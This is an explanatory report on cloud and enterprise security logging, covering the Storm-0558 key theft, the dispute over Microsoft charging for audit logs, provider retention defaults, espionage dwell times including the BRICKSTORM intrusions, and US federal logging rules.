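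The most promising lead was an older intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device, and that the group captured a login token after Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network. Between April and August 2021 the intruders used that access to open internal documents, apparently looking for material on identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud. This is the only other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network that Microsoft knows of. The company suspects it is connected to the theft but has no direct evidence.

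On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation that linked the two events. It centred on a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft's correction on 12 March 2024 considerably weakened this explanation.

| Step | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump | Stated as a finding | Not withdrawn |
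| The dump contained the key | A timing error in the software let the key in | Microsoft has found no dump containing the key; the timing error affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment |
| Staff moved the dump to a debugging system on the corporate network | Stated as a finding, and as standard practice | It could have happened, because no rule then prohibited it |
| Storm-0558 took over an engineer's account that could reach the debugging system | Stated as a finding | Not withdrawn |
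| Storm-0558 copied the dump | The "most probable mechanism", without logs to confirm it | The leading hypothesis is still that key material left the secure environment through operational errors and that the group reached it through the engineer's account |

In its September account, Microsoft wrote that, because of its "log retention policies", it did not have "logs with specific evidence of this exfiltration by this actor". It named neither the logs nor the retention period. Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key, though a reader would naturally take this wording to mean that it knew the dump had contained the key and lacked only a record of the theft. Without the logs from 2021, Microsoft could not tell whether the key was stolen this way and the evidence had expired, or whether it was stolen some other way.

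Complete records of file access on the debugging system might have settled the question, because they would have listed the files the engineer's account copied in 2021. If no crash dump was among them, Microsoft could have ruled out its leading theory and concentrated on the others. Those records would have had to be kept for about two years, the time between that intrusion and the State Department's alert. Testing the hypothesis that an insider was involved when the key was created would require records from 2016.

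Microsoft realised soon after publication that the September account was inaccurate, and told the Board so in November. It did not correct the page until four months later, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers who believed the company had found and fixed the cause could not judge their risk. The criticism is fair, because nobody can be sure the route is closed without knowing how the key got out, and the Board regarded it as unresolved whether Storm-0558 had obtained other keys.

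Some evidence suggests that the group did not have another working key. Almost as soon as Microsoft blocked the stolen key, it saw the group try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing. A group with another working key would have had little reason to do that, unless it was saving the key for something more important. Microsoft also replaced the other signing keys and moved them to a better protected system.

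Microsoft's page on the investigation has no update after March 2024, and no later public finding appears to establish how Storm-0558 got the key.

The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their identity systems and to the private keys inside them. It said they should keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and keep some valuable types of log for ten years or more. For a key made in 2016 and still valid in June 2023, that would mean records spanning at least nine years. Tying retention to the life of the key is sensible because a stolen key remains useful for as long as systems accept it. Few organisations could afford to keep every log that long, but access to signing keys ought to be rare enough that logging it costs comparatively little.

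### Why investigators could still name the group

Investigators needed particular records from inside Microsoft, probably from 2021, to reconstruct the theft of the key. They attributed the intrusion mostly by comparing the 2023 activity with earlier cases, drawing on files on past intrusions and fresh evidence from servers the intruders were still using. Microsoft attributed the activity to Storm-0558 because the infrastructure and methods matched what it already knew of the group, and apparently did so before it understood the key's role.

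Microsoft listed 30 proxy servers running SoftEther, a VPN program, and eight servers with a web panel for using tokens. The proxies answered connections in a way typical of SoftEther, and presented a security certificate with an expiry date of 31 December 2037 and no "softether" in its subject field. The panel's login page had one of two file fingerprints. Any of the proxy features could occur on an unrelated server, but Microsoft combined them with the intruders' behaviour. That combination is better evidence than a list of addresses, for the reasons behind Unit 42's grading scheme. Microsoft was also somewhat lucky. It told the Board that Storm-0558 had previously used more sophisticated hidden networks, and that an earlier disruption had probably forced the group onto servers that were easier to recognise.

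The evidence that the group was based in China is more circumstantial. From April to July 2023 it was mostly active Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. China time, which are also office hours in Taiwan and Singapore. Its earlier targets included US and European diplomatic bodies and people connected to Taiwanese and Uyghur affairs. In this case it read the email of officials who dealt with China, shortly before the US Secretary of State visited Beijing. In July 2023 Microsoft had high confidence that Storm-0558 was a distinct group but only moderate confidence that it was based in China. By August 2024 Microsoft had renamed the group Antique Typhoon, using "Typhoon" because it reserves that name for Chinese state actors.

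The FBI and CISA judged the campaign consistent with a sophisticated state actor, especially because of the group's knowledge of identity systems. After the breach became public, Google's Threat Analysis Group linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA. The Aurora intruders had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and where companies kept the keys that protect login cookies. A group with those interests is a natural suspect for the theft of a signing key. But the Board does not say whether the "entity" was a person, a company or a server, or what connected it to the earlier intrusions, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the link is.

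## The dispute over charging customers for security logs

The State Department had paid Microsoft extra for the log that exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion. American politicians and security officials had complained about such charges since early 2021. On 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the breach, Microsoft agreed to provide more logs at no extra charge, though it kept some features for customers who paid more.

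### What each licence included

Microsoft sold its office software to large organisations mainly as E3 and the more expensive E5, with government equivalents called G3 and G5. All four included an audit log of what users and administrators do in email, file sharing and other services. E3 and G3 came with the standard tier of this log, and E5 and G5 came with the premium tier.

Microsoft's *Questions for Brad Smith* (2021), written answers to Congress on behalf of the company's president, compares the two logging tiers for government customers. The lower tier recorded more than 400 kinds of event and kept them for 90 days. The higher tier added only two kinds, one for opening mail (MailItemsAccessed) and one for sending it, and kept mail, file-sharing and identity records for a year. With a further licence, customers could keep records for ten years.

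The price of the mail-access record is hard to establish. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, asked Microsoft for the cost difference between G3 and G5, but the company said only that pricing depended on many factors. Customers also could not buy the record by itself. A G3 customer could buy the higher tier without moving to G5, but only in a bundle, and even the smallest bundle included other features.

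E3 customers had some evidence, including some sign-in records, but Directions on Microsoft (2023), an advisory firm, noted that Office 365 kept these records for only seven days. E3 and the cheaper plans did not record which individual mailbox items had been read.

Microsoft notified one victim of Storm-0558 of unauthorised access to its mail, but the security company Volexity could find nothing to corroborate the warning. "The incident was invisible to us with the data at our disposal," wrote Volexity's president, Steven Adair, who blamed the customer's E3 licence, according to SC Media's *Email hack prompts call for Microsoft to make security logs free*. The victim had been warned and had hired specialists, so neither inattention nor lack of skill explains why it could not confirm the intrusion itself.

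### The quarrel after SolarWinds

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software. The US government later identified the intruders as Russian intelligence. They entered at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and often read email and files held in Microsoft's products. On 8 January 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Microsoft's cloud offered limited logging except at premium levels, which could prevent victims from working out where the intruders had gone and whether they were still there.

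At a hearing the next month, Congressman Jim Langevin asked Brad Smith whether logging was a "profit center" or a service Microsoft provided at cost, as Nextgov's *Hearing on Hack Prompts Call for Review of Government’s Cloud Procurement* (2021) reported. Smith answered that Microsoft was a for-profit company and that, philanthropy aside, it designed everything it did to generate a return. Congresswoman Katie Porter asked whether Microsoft should be liable for selling cloud services without all the available logging. Smith said that companies should have to follow reasonable security practices, but that this was not the most important issue for the hearing.

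In March 2021, Reuters reported that CISA had budgeted more than $150 million from a new $650 million fund to pay Microsoft, largely to help other agencies upgrade their contracts (Carrier Management, 2021). Officials had sought the premium logs after finding that missing logs made recent state-backed intrusions much harder to investigate. Senator Ron Wyden objected to rewarding a company for selling insecure software. Microsoft responded that all its cloud products had security features, but that larger organisations might need deeper logs and the means to investigate them.

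In April Microsoft offered federal customers the higher tier free for a year. Wyden called this far short of what was needed, and Langevin said it "buys us a year", according to an Associated Press report in KSTP's *SolarWinds hacking campaign puts Microsoft in the hot seat* (2021). The same report noted that even the best logging does not prevent a break-in. Microsoft had its full suite of security products but did not notice the SolarWinds intruders in its network until FireEye raised the alarm. Wyden argued that even if the logs had failed to expose the campaign, they would still have given investigators a record of where the intruders went and what they took.

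The free year solved the problem only briefly. The Commerce Department had emails stolen in the SolarWinds campaign, yet it had no premium licence when Storm-0558 read its mail in 2023. Cyware's *CISA Director* (2022) had noted the previous November that Jen Easterly, CISA's director, was renewing the call for companies such as Microsoft to stop charging extra for basic security features.

### Microsoft's concession in July 2023

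Storm-0558 gave the critics a much clearer example, because a single paid log record had exposed the intrusion. The day after Microsoft disclosed it, officials at an FBI and CISA briefing were still pressing for free logs, including this one. They said they had worked with Microsoft for months to decide which types of logs customers should get without paying a premium (Geller, 2023, *Email Hacking Campaign Ups Pressure on Microsoft Over Fees*).

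Wyden compared the charge to selling a car and then charging extra for seat belts and airbags, a comparison Langevin had made two years earlier. In a letter quoted by his office in *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft*, Wyden added that after SolarWinds, Microsoft had blamed its customers for using the default logging settings that Microsoft itself had chosen. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was evaluating feedback and "open to other models".

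In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft announced that from September 2023 it would start giving standard customers worldwide detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data that only premium customers had received. It would also raise the standard retention period from 90 days to 180. Two years earlier, Microsoft had told Congress that the higher tier added two kinds of event for government customers and four for everyone else. Either it counted differently in 2023 or the gap between the tiers had grown considerably during the dispute.

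Both Microsoft and CISA presented the change as the result of cooperation. heise online's *Microsoft responds to online Exchange fiasco* interpreted the two announcements as evidence that CISA had applied pressure, and noted that European security authorities had said nothing, although Western European governments were prominent among the victims. The timing supports the idea of pressure. Microsoft and CISA had already discussed the log types for about a year, so they must have done some of the work in advance, but Microsoft promised the change only after a public embarrassment.

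The longer retention period would have helped with part of the investigation. *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack* (Foley, 2023) quotes an analyst who said that in September 2023 Microsoft was advising customers to check their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. The analyst said an E3 customer could look back only to June 2023 and an E5 customer only to September 2022, unless they had arranged to keep records longer. With 180 days of logs, the E3 customer could have looked back to mid-March 2023. That would cover the known email thefts, if the right events were logged, but not any activity in the previous two years.

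The rollout to federal agencies took longer. After a six-month pilot, CISA announced in February 2024 that every agency using Microsoft's audit product would get the expanded logs, whatever its licence. Microsoft would turn the logs on automatically and apply the 180-day retention period. CISA also wrote a playbook explaining each new log and how to use it, which matters because an agency that had never paid for the logs was unlikely to have anyone experienced in reading them.

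### The Review Board's recommendation

The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that some cloud companies, including Microsoft until recently, charged extra for detailed security logging, and wrote that this "should stop". It recommended that providers work with a task force led by CISA to set a minimum standard for the industry. Under that standard, all access to a customer's business data would produce a record. The customer could see the record at no extra charge, and the provider would keep it for at least six months by default.

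The six months matched what Microsoft had already promised. The demand for records of *all* access went further, since it covered more than email and explicitly included access by the provider itself. Those records would help a customer whose intruder came in through the provider's own staff or systems without using any of the customer's accounts.

The Board also wanted customers to be able to see which tokens came from the same login. Customers' logs did not show this during Storm-0558, which made the intruders' tokens hard to follow. The shared session identifiers that Microsoft announced in 2025 meet much of this request.

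In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2024, Smith accepted responsibility for every finding in the Board's report and said that Microsoft would carry out all 16 recommendations that applied to it (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*).

### Who should pay for the records

The best argument against charging is that only the provider can make these records. A company that runs its own mail server can change the logging settings or install other software, but no customer can install anything on Microsoft's servers. Standard customers could get around the 90-day limit by exporting their audit log and storing it for as long as they liked, but an export cannot contain an event that Microsoft never recorded. Goldstein, in *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins*, wrote for CISA that asking organisations to pay more for necessary logs was likely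 to result in inadequate visibility. The experiences of Volexity's client and the Commerce Department support this view.

Microsoft's defence rests partly on expense. It had never collected the mail-access records for customers such as Commerce, so giving them to everyone meant storing more data. Asked in 2024 why it had taken a major breach to widen access, Smith said there had been "a real focus on the real costs" of keeping logs but that the company should have recognised the need sooner, according to Axios' *Microsoft takes its apology tour around Washington* (2024). The costs are real, but they cannot have been prohibitive, because Microsoft agreed to absorb them for its standard customers while also doubling the retention period. In early 2021 its security business was bringing in $10 billion a year, 40% more than the year before. Smith's answer to Langevin also makes it hard to argue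 that the company charged only to recover its costs.

Another defence of charging is that most customers would never read the logs. The Board's evidence supports this, but a customer can ignore a log for months and still need it when a warning arrives. By then investigators have much less to search, because they know which accounts to check and roughly what period. Volexity was ready to do that work but did not have the logs it needed.

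Microsoft's claim that larger organisations need deeper logs is weaker, because an organisation's size is a poor guide to whether a foreign government wants to read its email. The victims of Storm-0558 included three think tanks, as well as four educational bodies outside the United States.

Smith's testimony at the 2024 hearing unintentionally supported the critics, because customers need logs if they are supposed to catch intrusions that the provider misses. *US lawmakers grill Microsoft president over China ties, hacks* (Lincoln Daily News, 2024) reported that when Congressman Bennie Thompson complained that the State Department had discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, Smith replied, "That's the way it should work," because no single organisation can see everything.

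Providers should probably include the records and several months of storage in the basic price, and charge for longer storage and for analysis. The Board took a similar view, but accepted that many customers would still need extra tools, from the provider or someone else, to make good use of their logs.

### What remained paid, and what customers had to turn on

Microsoft's 2023 terms come fairly close to that division. According to the summary in *Richer log data 180 day retention for Purview Audit Standard* (kurtsh, 2023), Premium customers kept a default retention period of one year, extendable to ten with another licence. They also kept the "intelligent insights" feature, which helps investigators judge how far a compromise extends.

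| | E3 and G3 before the change | E3 and G3 after it | E5 and G5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of opened mail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Default retention | 90 days | 180 days | One year for mail, file-sharing and identity records |
| Retention of up to ten years | No | No | With a further licence |
| Intelligent insights | No | No | Yes |

Microsoft lists later changes to the product on a public roadmap.

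Customers may be entitled to a log that their system is not recording. Redmond (2023), in *Enable the MailItemsAccessed Event for Exchange Online Mailboxes*, told E3 customers that they could now capture MailItemsAccessed events without paying for the premium tier, but might first have to correct the audit settings on some mailboxes. Microsoft promised to turn the new logs on for federal agencies. Other customers can check whether the event is being recorded by opening a message in a test mailbox and then searching the audit log for the entry.

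Amazon Web Services instead charges for data-access logs by the number of events. A firm can pay to log one sensitive archive without paying to log the others, which Microsoft's bundles did not allow. But it has to guess which archive an intruder will want, and one that is accessed often may be expensive to log. The Board found that Microsoft and other providers did not offer records like MailItemsAccessed for every type of critical business data.

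The benefit of the wider access is harder to judge. The Board wrote that MailItemsAccessed had enabled the detection of other state-backed intrusions into Exchange Online, but it named none. It finished its review in March 2024, a month after the rollout to all federal agencies began, so most of those detections probably relied on licences that the victims had paid for. When CISA announced the rollout, it cited the State Department's discovery as proof of the logs' value, but the department had also paid for its access. A proper test would be a case in which an E3 customer used the newly free records to detect an intrusion or establish its extent.

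Some intruders also do things that the mail records do not cover. Security Risk Advisors' *“Payroll Pirate” Campaign* describes a more recent campaign in which intruders hijacked login sessions at several organisations and explored their systems through Microsoft Graph, an interface that programs use to read data in Microsoft 365. Some of the stolen tokens let them read the staff directory and read and change files. A customer that had only the mail-access record would have missed this exploration, which was visible only in a separate log of Graph activity.

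## How long cloud logs last and how long intruders stay

A customer that has turned on every useful log can still lose the records if its provider deletes them before anyone discovers the intrusion. Many cloud logs last 90 days or less unless the customer arranges longer storage, while some espionage groups go unnoticed for more than a year.

### What providers keep by default

The large cloud providers turn on control-plane logs automatically but leave most data-access logs off. Control-plane logs stay fairly small, and providers store them free for a time. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a control-plane log that covers the past 90 days and that customers cannot alter. AWS's *Logging data events* says that data-access events are not recorded by default and that customers are charged for recording them. Google also leaves its data-access logs off, except for its data-analysis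 service BigQuery, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* cautions that they can be large and add to storage costs. Azure's activity log does not normally record reads. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* assigns events such as fetching a password from a key vault to separate "resource logs", which customers have to turn on.

The table also covers Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, and two widely used services from other companies, Okta for sign-in and GitHub for hosting source code. The retention periods for Okta come from its *Workforce Identity Cloud Customer Data Retention Policy* (2025), and those for GitHub come from its *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*.

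| Record | Type | Default setting | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail management events | Control-plane | On | 90 days |
| AWS CloudTrail data events | Data-access | Off | Set by the customer |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity logs | Control-plane | Always on | 400 days |
| Google Cloud Data Access logs | Data-access | Off, except for BigQuery | 30 days once on |
| Azure activity log (Microsoft) | Control-plane | On | 90 days |
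| Azure resource logs (Microsoft) | Data-access | Off | Set by the customer |
| Entra sign-in and audit logs (Microsoft) | Sign-ins and account changes | On | 7 days free, 30 days with a paid licence |
| Graph activity logs (Microsoft) | Data-access | Off | None unless the customer exports them |
| Microsoft 365 audit log (Microsoft) | Both | On | 180 days, or one year for some E5 records |
| GitHub audit log | Account and settings changes | On | 180 days |
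| GitHub Git events | Data-access | On | 7 days |
| Okta System Log | Sign-ins and account changes | On | 90 days |

Google keeps control-plane logs for 400 days at no charge, and customers cannot shorten that period. This suggests that keeping these logs for more than a year costs a provider little, so the 90 days that AWS and Azure provide seems stingy.

The most worrying figure in the table is the seven days that GitHub keeps Git events. According to documentation from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, these events include cloning a repository (copying all of it), fetching updates and pushing changes. If a thief clones a company's source code on a Monday, the record will be gone by Tuesday of the following week unless the company has copied it elsewhere. GitHub also shows only the past three months of its audit log unless the user enters a date range, so a hurried investigator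 could think the older half was lost.

Some events appear in two logs with different retention periods. Entra deletes its own sign-in records after 30 days at most, but the Microsoft 365 audit log also contains Entra records and keeps them for at least 180 days. Whether Microsoft keeps a record for a year instead depends on the licence of the user whose action created it. If an intruder uses a guest account, Microsoft keeps the records for only 180 days, even if every employee has an E5 licence.

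A late upgrade does not recover lost sign-in or mail records. According to Microsoft, a customer that moves from the free version of Entra to a paid one can see only the seven days of sign-in records that still exist. Microsoft 365 sets each record's expiry date when it stores the record, and later changes to the licence or policy do not alter that date.

The defaults also keep some records longer than others. Suppose an intruder signs in with a stolen Entra password, creates an account on Azure and clones a GitHub repository, all on the same day, and the company finds out 60 days later. It can still find the record of the account being created. But Entra has deleted the record of the sign-in and GitHub has deleted the record of the cloning, so the company may never learn that the intruder took its source code.

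The provider sometimes has evidence that the customer has lost. Okta removes entries from the customer's System Log after 90 days but keeps its own infrastructure logs for up to 12 months. A customer that relies on its provider's internal logs gets only what the provider chooses to share, as the Commerce Department found after Storm-0558.

### Dwell times in Mandiant's investigations

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the best-known figures for dwell time, based on the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

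The overall median dwell time is low partly because many criminals reveal themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who cannot collect a ransom in secret. Spies have no such reason to reveal themselves, so an organisation whose secrets might interest a foreign government should plan its log retention around the espionage figure.

With a median of 122 days, at least half of the espionage cases went unnoticed for longer than a 90-day log covers. Even the 14-day median is longer than the free version of Entra keeps its logs or GitHub keeps Git events.

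### The BRICKSTORM campaign

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a machine. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of intrusions that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025. The victims were mainly American law firms, technology companies, outsourcing companies and online software providers. Google attributes the activity to a group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related clusters, all of which it suspects have links to China. It believes the intruders wanted information on national security and trade from the law firms, and access to customers' data from the software providers. They could also steal material from the technology companies to help them find new flaws to exploit.

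The intruders usually seem to have entered through appliances at the edge of the network, such as remote-access gateways. In at least one case they used a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet available. Malware on the appliance probably captured passwords, which the intruders then used to log in to vCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual servers. They installed BRICKSTORM there and edited a startup script so that the malware would run again after a restart. They typically worked through one infected machine and kept two or more others as backups.

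On one vCenter server, the intruders also added a program that could capture the passwords of administrators who logged in through its web page. They made the change entirely in memory, which avoided altering a configuration file or triggering a restart that someone might have noticed.

BRICKSTORM can relay network traffic, so the intruders could connect from their own workstation as if they were inside the victim's network. They logged in to internal code-hosting systems with valid credentials and downloaded repositories as ZIP files. They read email through applications registered in Entra that had permission to open any mailbox. They targeted the mailboxes of developers, system administrators and people working on matters of interest to the Chinese government.

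Little of this left evidence where security teams usually look. The appliances could not run EDR, and many organisations had left them out of their central logging or had no complete list of them. These devices also have little onboard storage (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*), so they may hold few traces even when investigators get to them. The intruders did not reuse malware files or control domains across victims, so indicators from one case were of little use in the next.

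After one victim had started responding, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer that kept it from making network connections until a date months later. Searching the network logs for its connections would have found nothing before that date, and an organisation that closed its investigation after a few quiet weeks would have missed it.

The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Yoder and colleagues consistently struggled to establish how the intruders had got in, because in many cases the victim no longer had logs from the time of entry, and the intruders had also run scripts to hide how they entered. In several cases, Mandiant could see that the intruders had operated from an edge appliance early on but could not prove that they had exploited a flaw in it.

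A victim in this position, like Microsoft after the theft of its key, cannot be sure that it has closed the intruder's way in. Mandiant warns that the victim may also have to disclose a worst-case theft to its customers.

US government investigators ran into the same difficulty. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes intruders who on 11 April 2024 used a web shell (a malicious page that runs commands) already on a victim's web server. The agencies could not determine from the evidence when the intruders had planted it or how they first got into the server. That day the intruders copied the password database from a domain controller in the outer part of the network. On 12 April they used another account's credentials to reach a second domain controller, on the internal network. The agencies do not know how they got those credentials.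 The intruders kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, 510 days after the first recorded activity.

Losing the entry records probably makes attribution harder too. The three agencies attribute BRICKSTORM to actors sponsored by the Chinese state. CrowdStrike, another security company, calls a group behind these attacks Warp Panda, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On VMware ‘Brickstorm’ Attacks*. Others treat UNC5221 as the same group as Silk Typhoon, but Google does not. Details such as the flaw an intruder exploited on the first day and the address they came from could help settle such questions.

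### A domain controller copied and deleted in 28 minutes

In at least two cases, the intruders used vCenter to clone important Windows servers, including domain controllers and password vaults. Yoder and colleagues give sample entries from vCenter's log for 1 April 2025, in which DC01 is the domain controller and esxi01 and esxi02 are physical hosts.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 03:37:40 | The local vSphere administrator account starts a clone task |
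| 03:37:49 | vCenter begins cloning DC01 on esxi01 to DC01-clone on esxi02 |
| 03:42:07 | vCenter finishes the clone |
| 04:05:40 | The same account starts a task to destroy a virtual machine |
| 04:05:47 | vCenter removes DC01-clone |

The copying took a little over four minutes, and the finished clone existed for less than 24 minutes. In that time the intruder could open the clone's disk and take the Active Directory database, which holds the credentials for accounts across the network. The intruder never switched the clone on, so its security software never ran. DC01's own logs would have contained nothing unusual.

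The vCenter entries are therefore almost the only evidence of the theft, and they are incomplete. They do not record what the intruder took from the disk or any network address, and the account is a built-in one that several people might share. To trace the intruder, investigators would need records of who logged in to vCenter that morning and from where. If the company kept both logs for 90 days, it would have lost them by the start of July.

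Another sample covers the installation of BRICKSTORM on a vCenter server. At 06:45:32 the intruder used the administrator account to create a new local account, and soon gave it permission to run commands. At 06:52:03 someone connected with that account from an appliance the intruders had already compromised. BRICKSTORM appeared on the server at 06:53:39, and by 06:58:12, less than 13 minutes after creating the account, the intruder had deleted it. An administrator who reviewed the account list that afternoon would have found nothing wrong, because only the log showed that the account had existed.

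The connection record in this sample shows which appliance the intruder came from, so investigators can examine that machine next as they trace the intrusion back to the point of entry. But the intruder may have installed BRICKSTORM on vCenter weeks or months after the original break-in, so the appliance's log has to go back even further.

Mandiant advises searching vCenter logs for clones of servers that hold credentials, especially clones deleted soon afterwards. The intruders mostly made these clones between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China. Like Storm-0558's office hours, these times are a weak clue to where the intruders were.

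### Older evidence in backups and on Windows servers

Some victims had evidence older than their logs. In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM from a machine before the investigation, and Mandiant found it only in backup images, which are copies of a whole disk made for recovery. Several Mandiant customers discovered the malware by scanning their backups for its characteristic patterns.

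Backups can also help to date an intrusion. If a company keeps monthly images for two years, the last image without the malware and the first one with it narrow the installation date to a one-month window. An image may also contain log entries that the live system has since deleted. However, backups do not record what happened between images, and few companies are likely to have backed up an appliance they had forgotten they owned.

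Windows servers keep a User Access Log separately from their ordinary event logs, and it often goes back much further. It records attempts by other machines to connect using an account. Appliances should rarely log in to Windows computers, so an entry with an appliance's address may reveal an intruder's movements long after the event logs have expired. The log includes both successful and failed attempts, so investigators cannot assume that the intruder got in.

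Windows also keeps traces, called shellbags, of the folders each user has browsed. If they suggest that a service account was used to look through another user's stored browser passwords, a person was probably operating the account. Because shellbags list folders, they can indicate what interested an intruder but not which files were stolen.

Even appliances sometimes preserve more evidence than expected. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation of a related group, UNC6201, that had infected a Dell product used to protect virtual machines. The product's web logs still contained requests made before the compromise under the username "admin". These requests led the investigators to a default password that Dell had written into the software, and so to a previously unreported flaw. The group had been exploiting the flaw since at least mid-2024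 to move around inside networks it had already entered. The investigators could not confirm how it first got in.

### How long a log must last

To keep a record of the first day of an intrusion, the retention period must be at least as long as the dwell time plus the time it takes someone to save the logs after detection:

dwell time + saving delay ≤ retention period

Logs continue to expire while investigators work out which ones they need. With a fixed retention period, each day of delay in saving a log removes the oldest remaining day of the record. If a log goes back 90 days and saving it takes two weeks, it will include the first day of an intrusion only if someone discovers the intrusion within 76 days of its start.

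The table applies the condition to Mandiant's two longer dwell times, assuming that someone saves the logs on the day of detection. The days to spare are the longest someone could wait after detection and still save the logs from the first day of the intrusion.

| Retention period | Espionage median (122 days) | BRICKSTORM average (393 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | First 32 days missing | First 303 days missing; last 23% covered |
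| 180 days | Complete, with 58 days to spare | First 213 days missing; last 46% covered |
| 365 days | Complete, with 243 days to spare | First 28 days missing; last 93% covered |
| 900 days | Complete, with 778 days to spare | Complete, with 507 days to spare |

The 93% in the row for 365 days overstates how useful the log would be, because the missing 28 days include the entry. In the case CISA investigated, the intruders copied a password database and reached a domain controller on the internal network within two days of their first recorded activity. A log that omitted the first month would have shown the intruders using valid credentials for more than a year, but not how they obtained them. Saving the logs two weeks late would lengthen the gap to 42 days.

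Of the periods in the table, only 900 days covers the BRICKSTORM average. That is close to the thirty months that US federal rules required before 2026. Google's 400 days for control-plane logs would also cover the average if someone saved the logs within a week of detecting the intrusion. But this would have helped most of these victims little, because the intruders worked largely on the victims' own appliances and VMware servers, whose logs no cloud provider was keeping.

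The condition applies to each log separately. A company that keeps its VPN records for two years and its vCenter records for 90 days may know when an intruder arrived but not which servers they copied.

Saving the logs can be slow, even if the company acts at once. AWS customers can search the free event history in only one account and one region at a time, so a company with 50 accounts in ten regions would need 500 searches. AWS also offers separate storage that customers can search across accounts and regions, but they have to set it up before an intrusion for it to include the first day of the intrusion. Sending logs to central storage as systems write them removes most of the delay, because the provider's default retention limit no longer applies to those copies when the company detects the intrusion.

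### How reliable the dwell times are

These dwell times come only from Mandiant's cases, which are unlikely to be typical because organisations call Mandiant when they have found a serious problem and can pay for help. The figures also exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered, which may include some of the longest.

The BRICKSTORM figure is also an average, whereas the 14 and 122 days are medians. Yoder and colleagues do not give the number of cases or the range, so an organisation cannot use the average to work out what share of such intrusions a given retention period would cover. For example, three intrusions lasting 100, 200 and 879 days would average 393 days, and a year of logs would cover two of them completely. If all three lasted 393 days, the average would be the same, but a year of logs would not completely cover any of them.

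A more basic difficulty is that investigators estimate dwell time from the evidence that survives. If the logs go back only 90 days and the oldest already show the intruder, investigators know only that the intrusion lasted at least 90 days. They may find an earlier date in a backup or in the creation time of a malicious file, but intruders can falsify file times. Mandiant often could not determine how the BRICKSTORM intruders had entered, so some of its start dates are probably those of the earliest surviving trace rather than the actual entry, and the real average could well be longer. Organisations with short retention periods will also tend to record short dwell times, which could mislead them into thinking that their retention is adequate. The figure for North Korean IT workers is probably less affected, because an employer should know the day it hired someone.

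Other investigators' findings show that such intrusions were not limited to Mandiant's clients. CISA's case lasted at least 510 days, and CrowdStrike also tracked attacks on vCenter at American law firms, technology companies and manufacturers. Only the CISA case is dated, however, and one case is not enough to confirm the average.

Both Mandiant and Kutscher recommend keeping logs for well over 90 days, but neither gives a figure. Eighteen months seems a sensible minimum for the smaller records that show how an intruder entered and moved, such as sign-ins, appliance logs, vCenter events and control-plane changes. That would have covered the 510 days in CISA's case with about five weeks to spare. Keeping control-plane logs that long mostly requires changing a setting. Azure customers can export the activity log to a store that holds it for up to 12 years, where ingestion and the first 90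 days of storage are free. Data-access logs are so large that many organisations will be able to afford eighteen months of them only for their most valuable data.

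## US federal logging rules, from thirty months to twelve

From August 2021 to May 2026, the US government required its civilian agencies to keep most logs for thirty months. Most agencies never met the requirement. The replacement rule sets a minimum of twelve months, which is easier to meet. However, that is shorter than the BRICKSTORM intrusions, which lasted 393 days on average.

### What M-21-31 required

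The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and computer systems, issued memorandum M-21-31 in response to the SolarWinds intrusions and a presidential order that followed. The memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), graded logs by their usefulness for detecting threats, from criticality 0 (most useful) to 3 (least useful). It required agencies to move up through a series of event-logging (EL) tiers by adding less critical logs in stages.

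| Tier | Logs the agency keeps | Deadline | Agencies at this tier in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Some criticality 0 logs missing | None | 17 |
| EL1, basic | Criticality 0 | August 2022 | 3 |
| EL2, intermediate | Criticality 0 to 2 | February 2023 | 0 |
| EL3, advanced | All | August 2023 | 3 |

Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff could use them easily, and then for 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to use. They had to keep Google Cloud logs in active storage for only six months. A log's criticality determined when an agency had to start keeping it but did not affect the retention period, so agencies had to keep DNS queries as long as records of new administrator accounts, although DNS queries are far more numerous.

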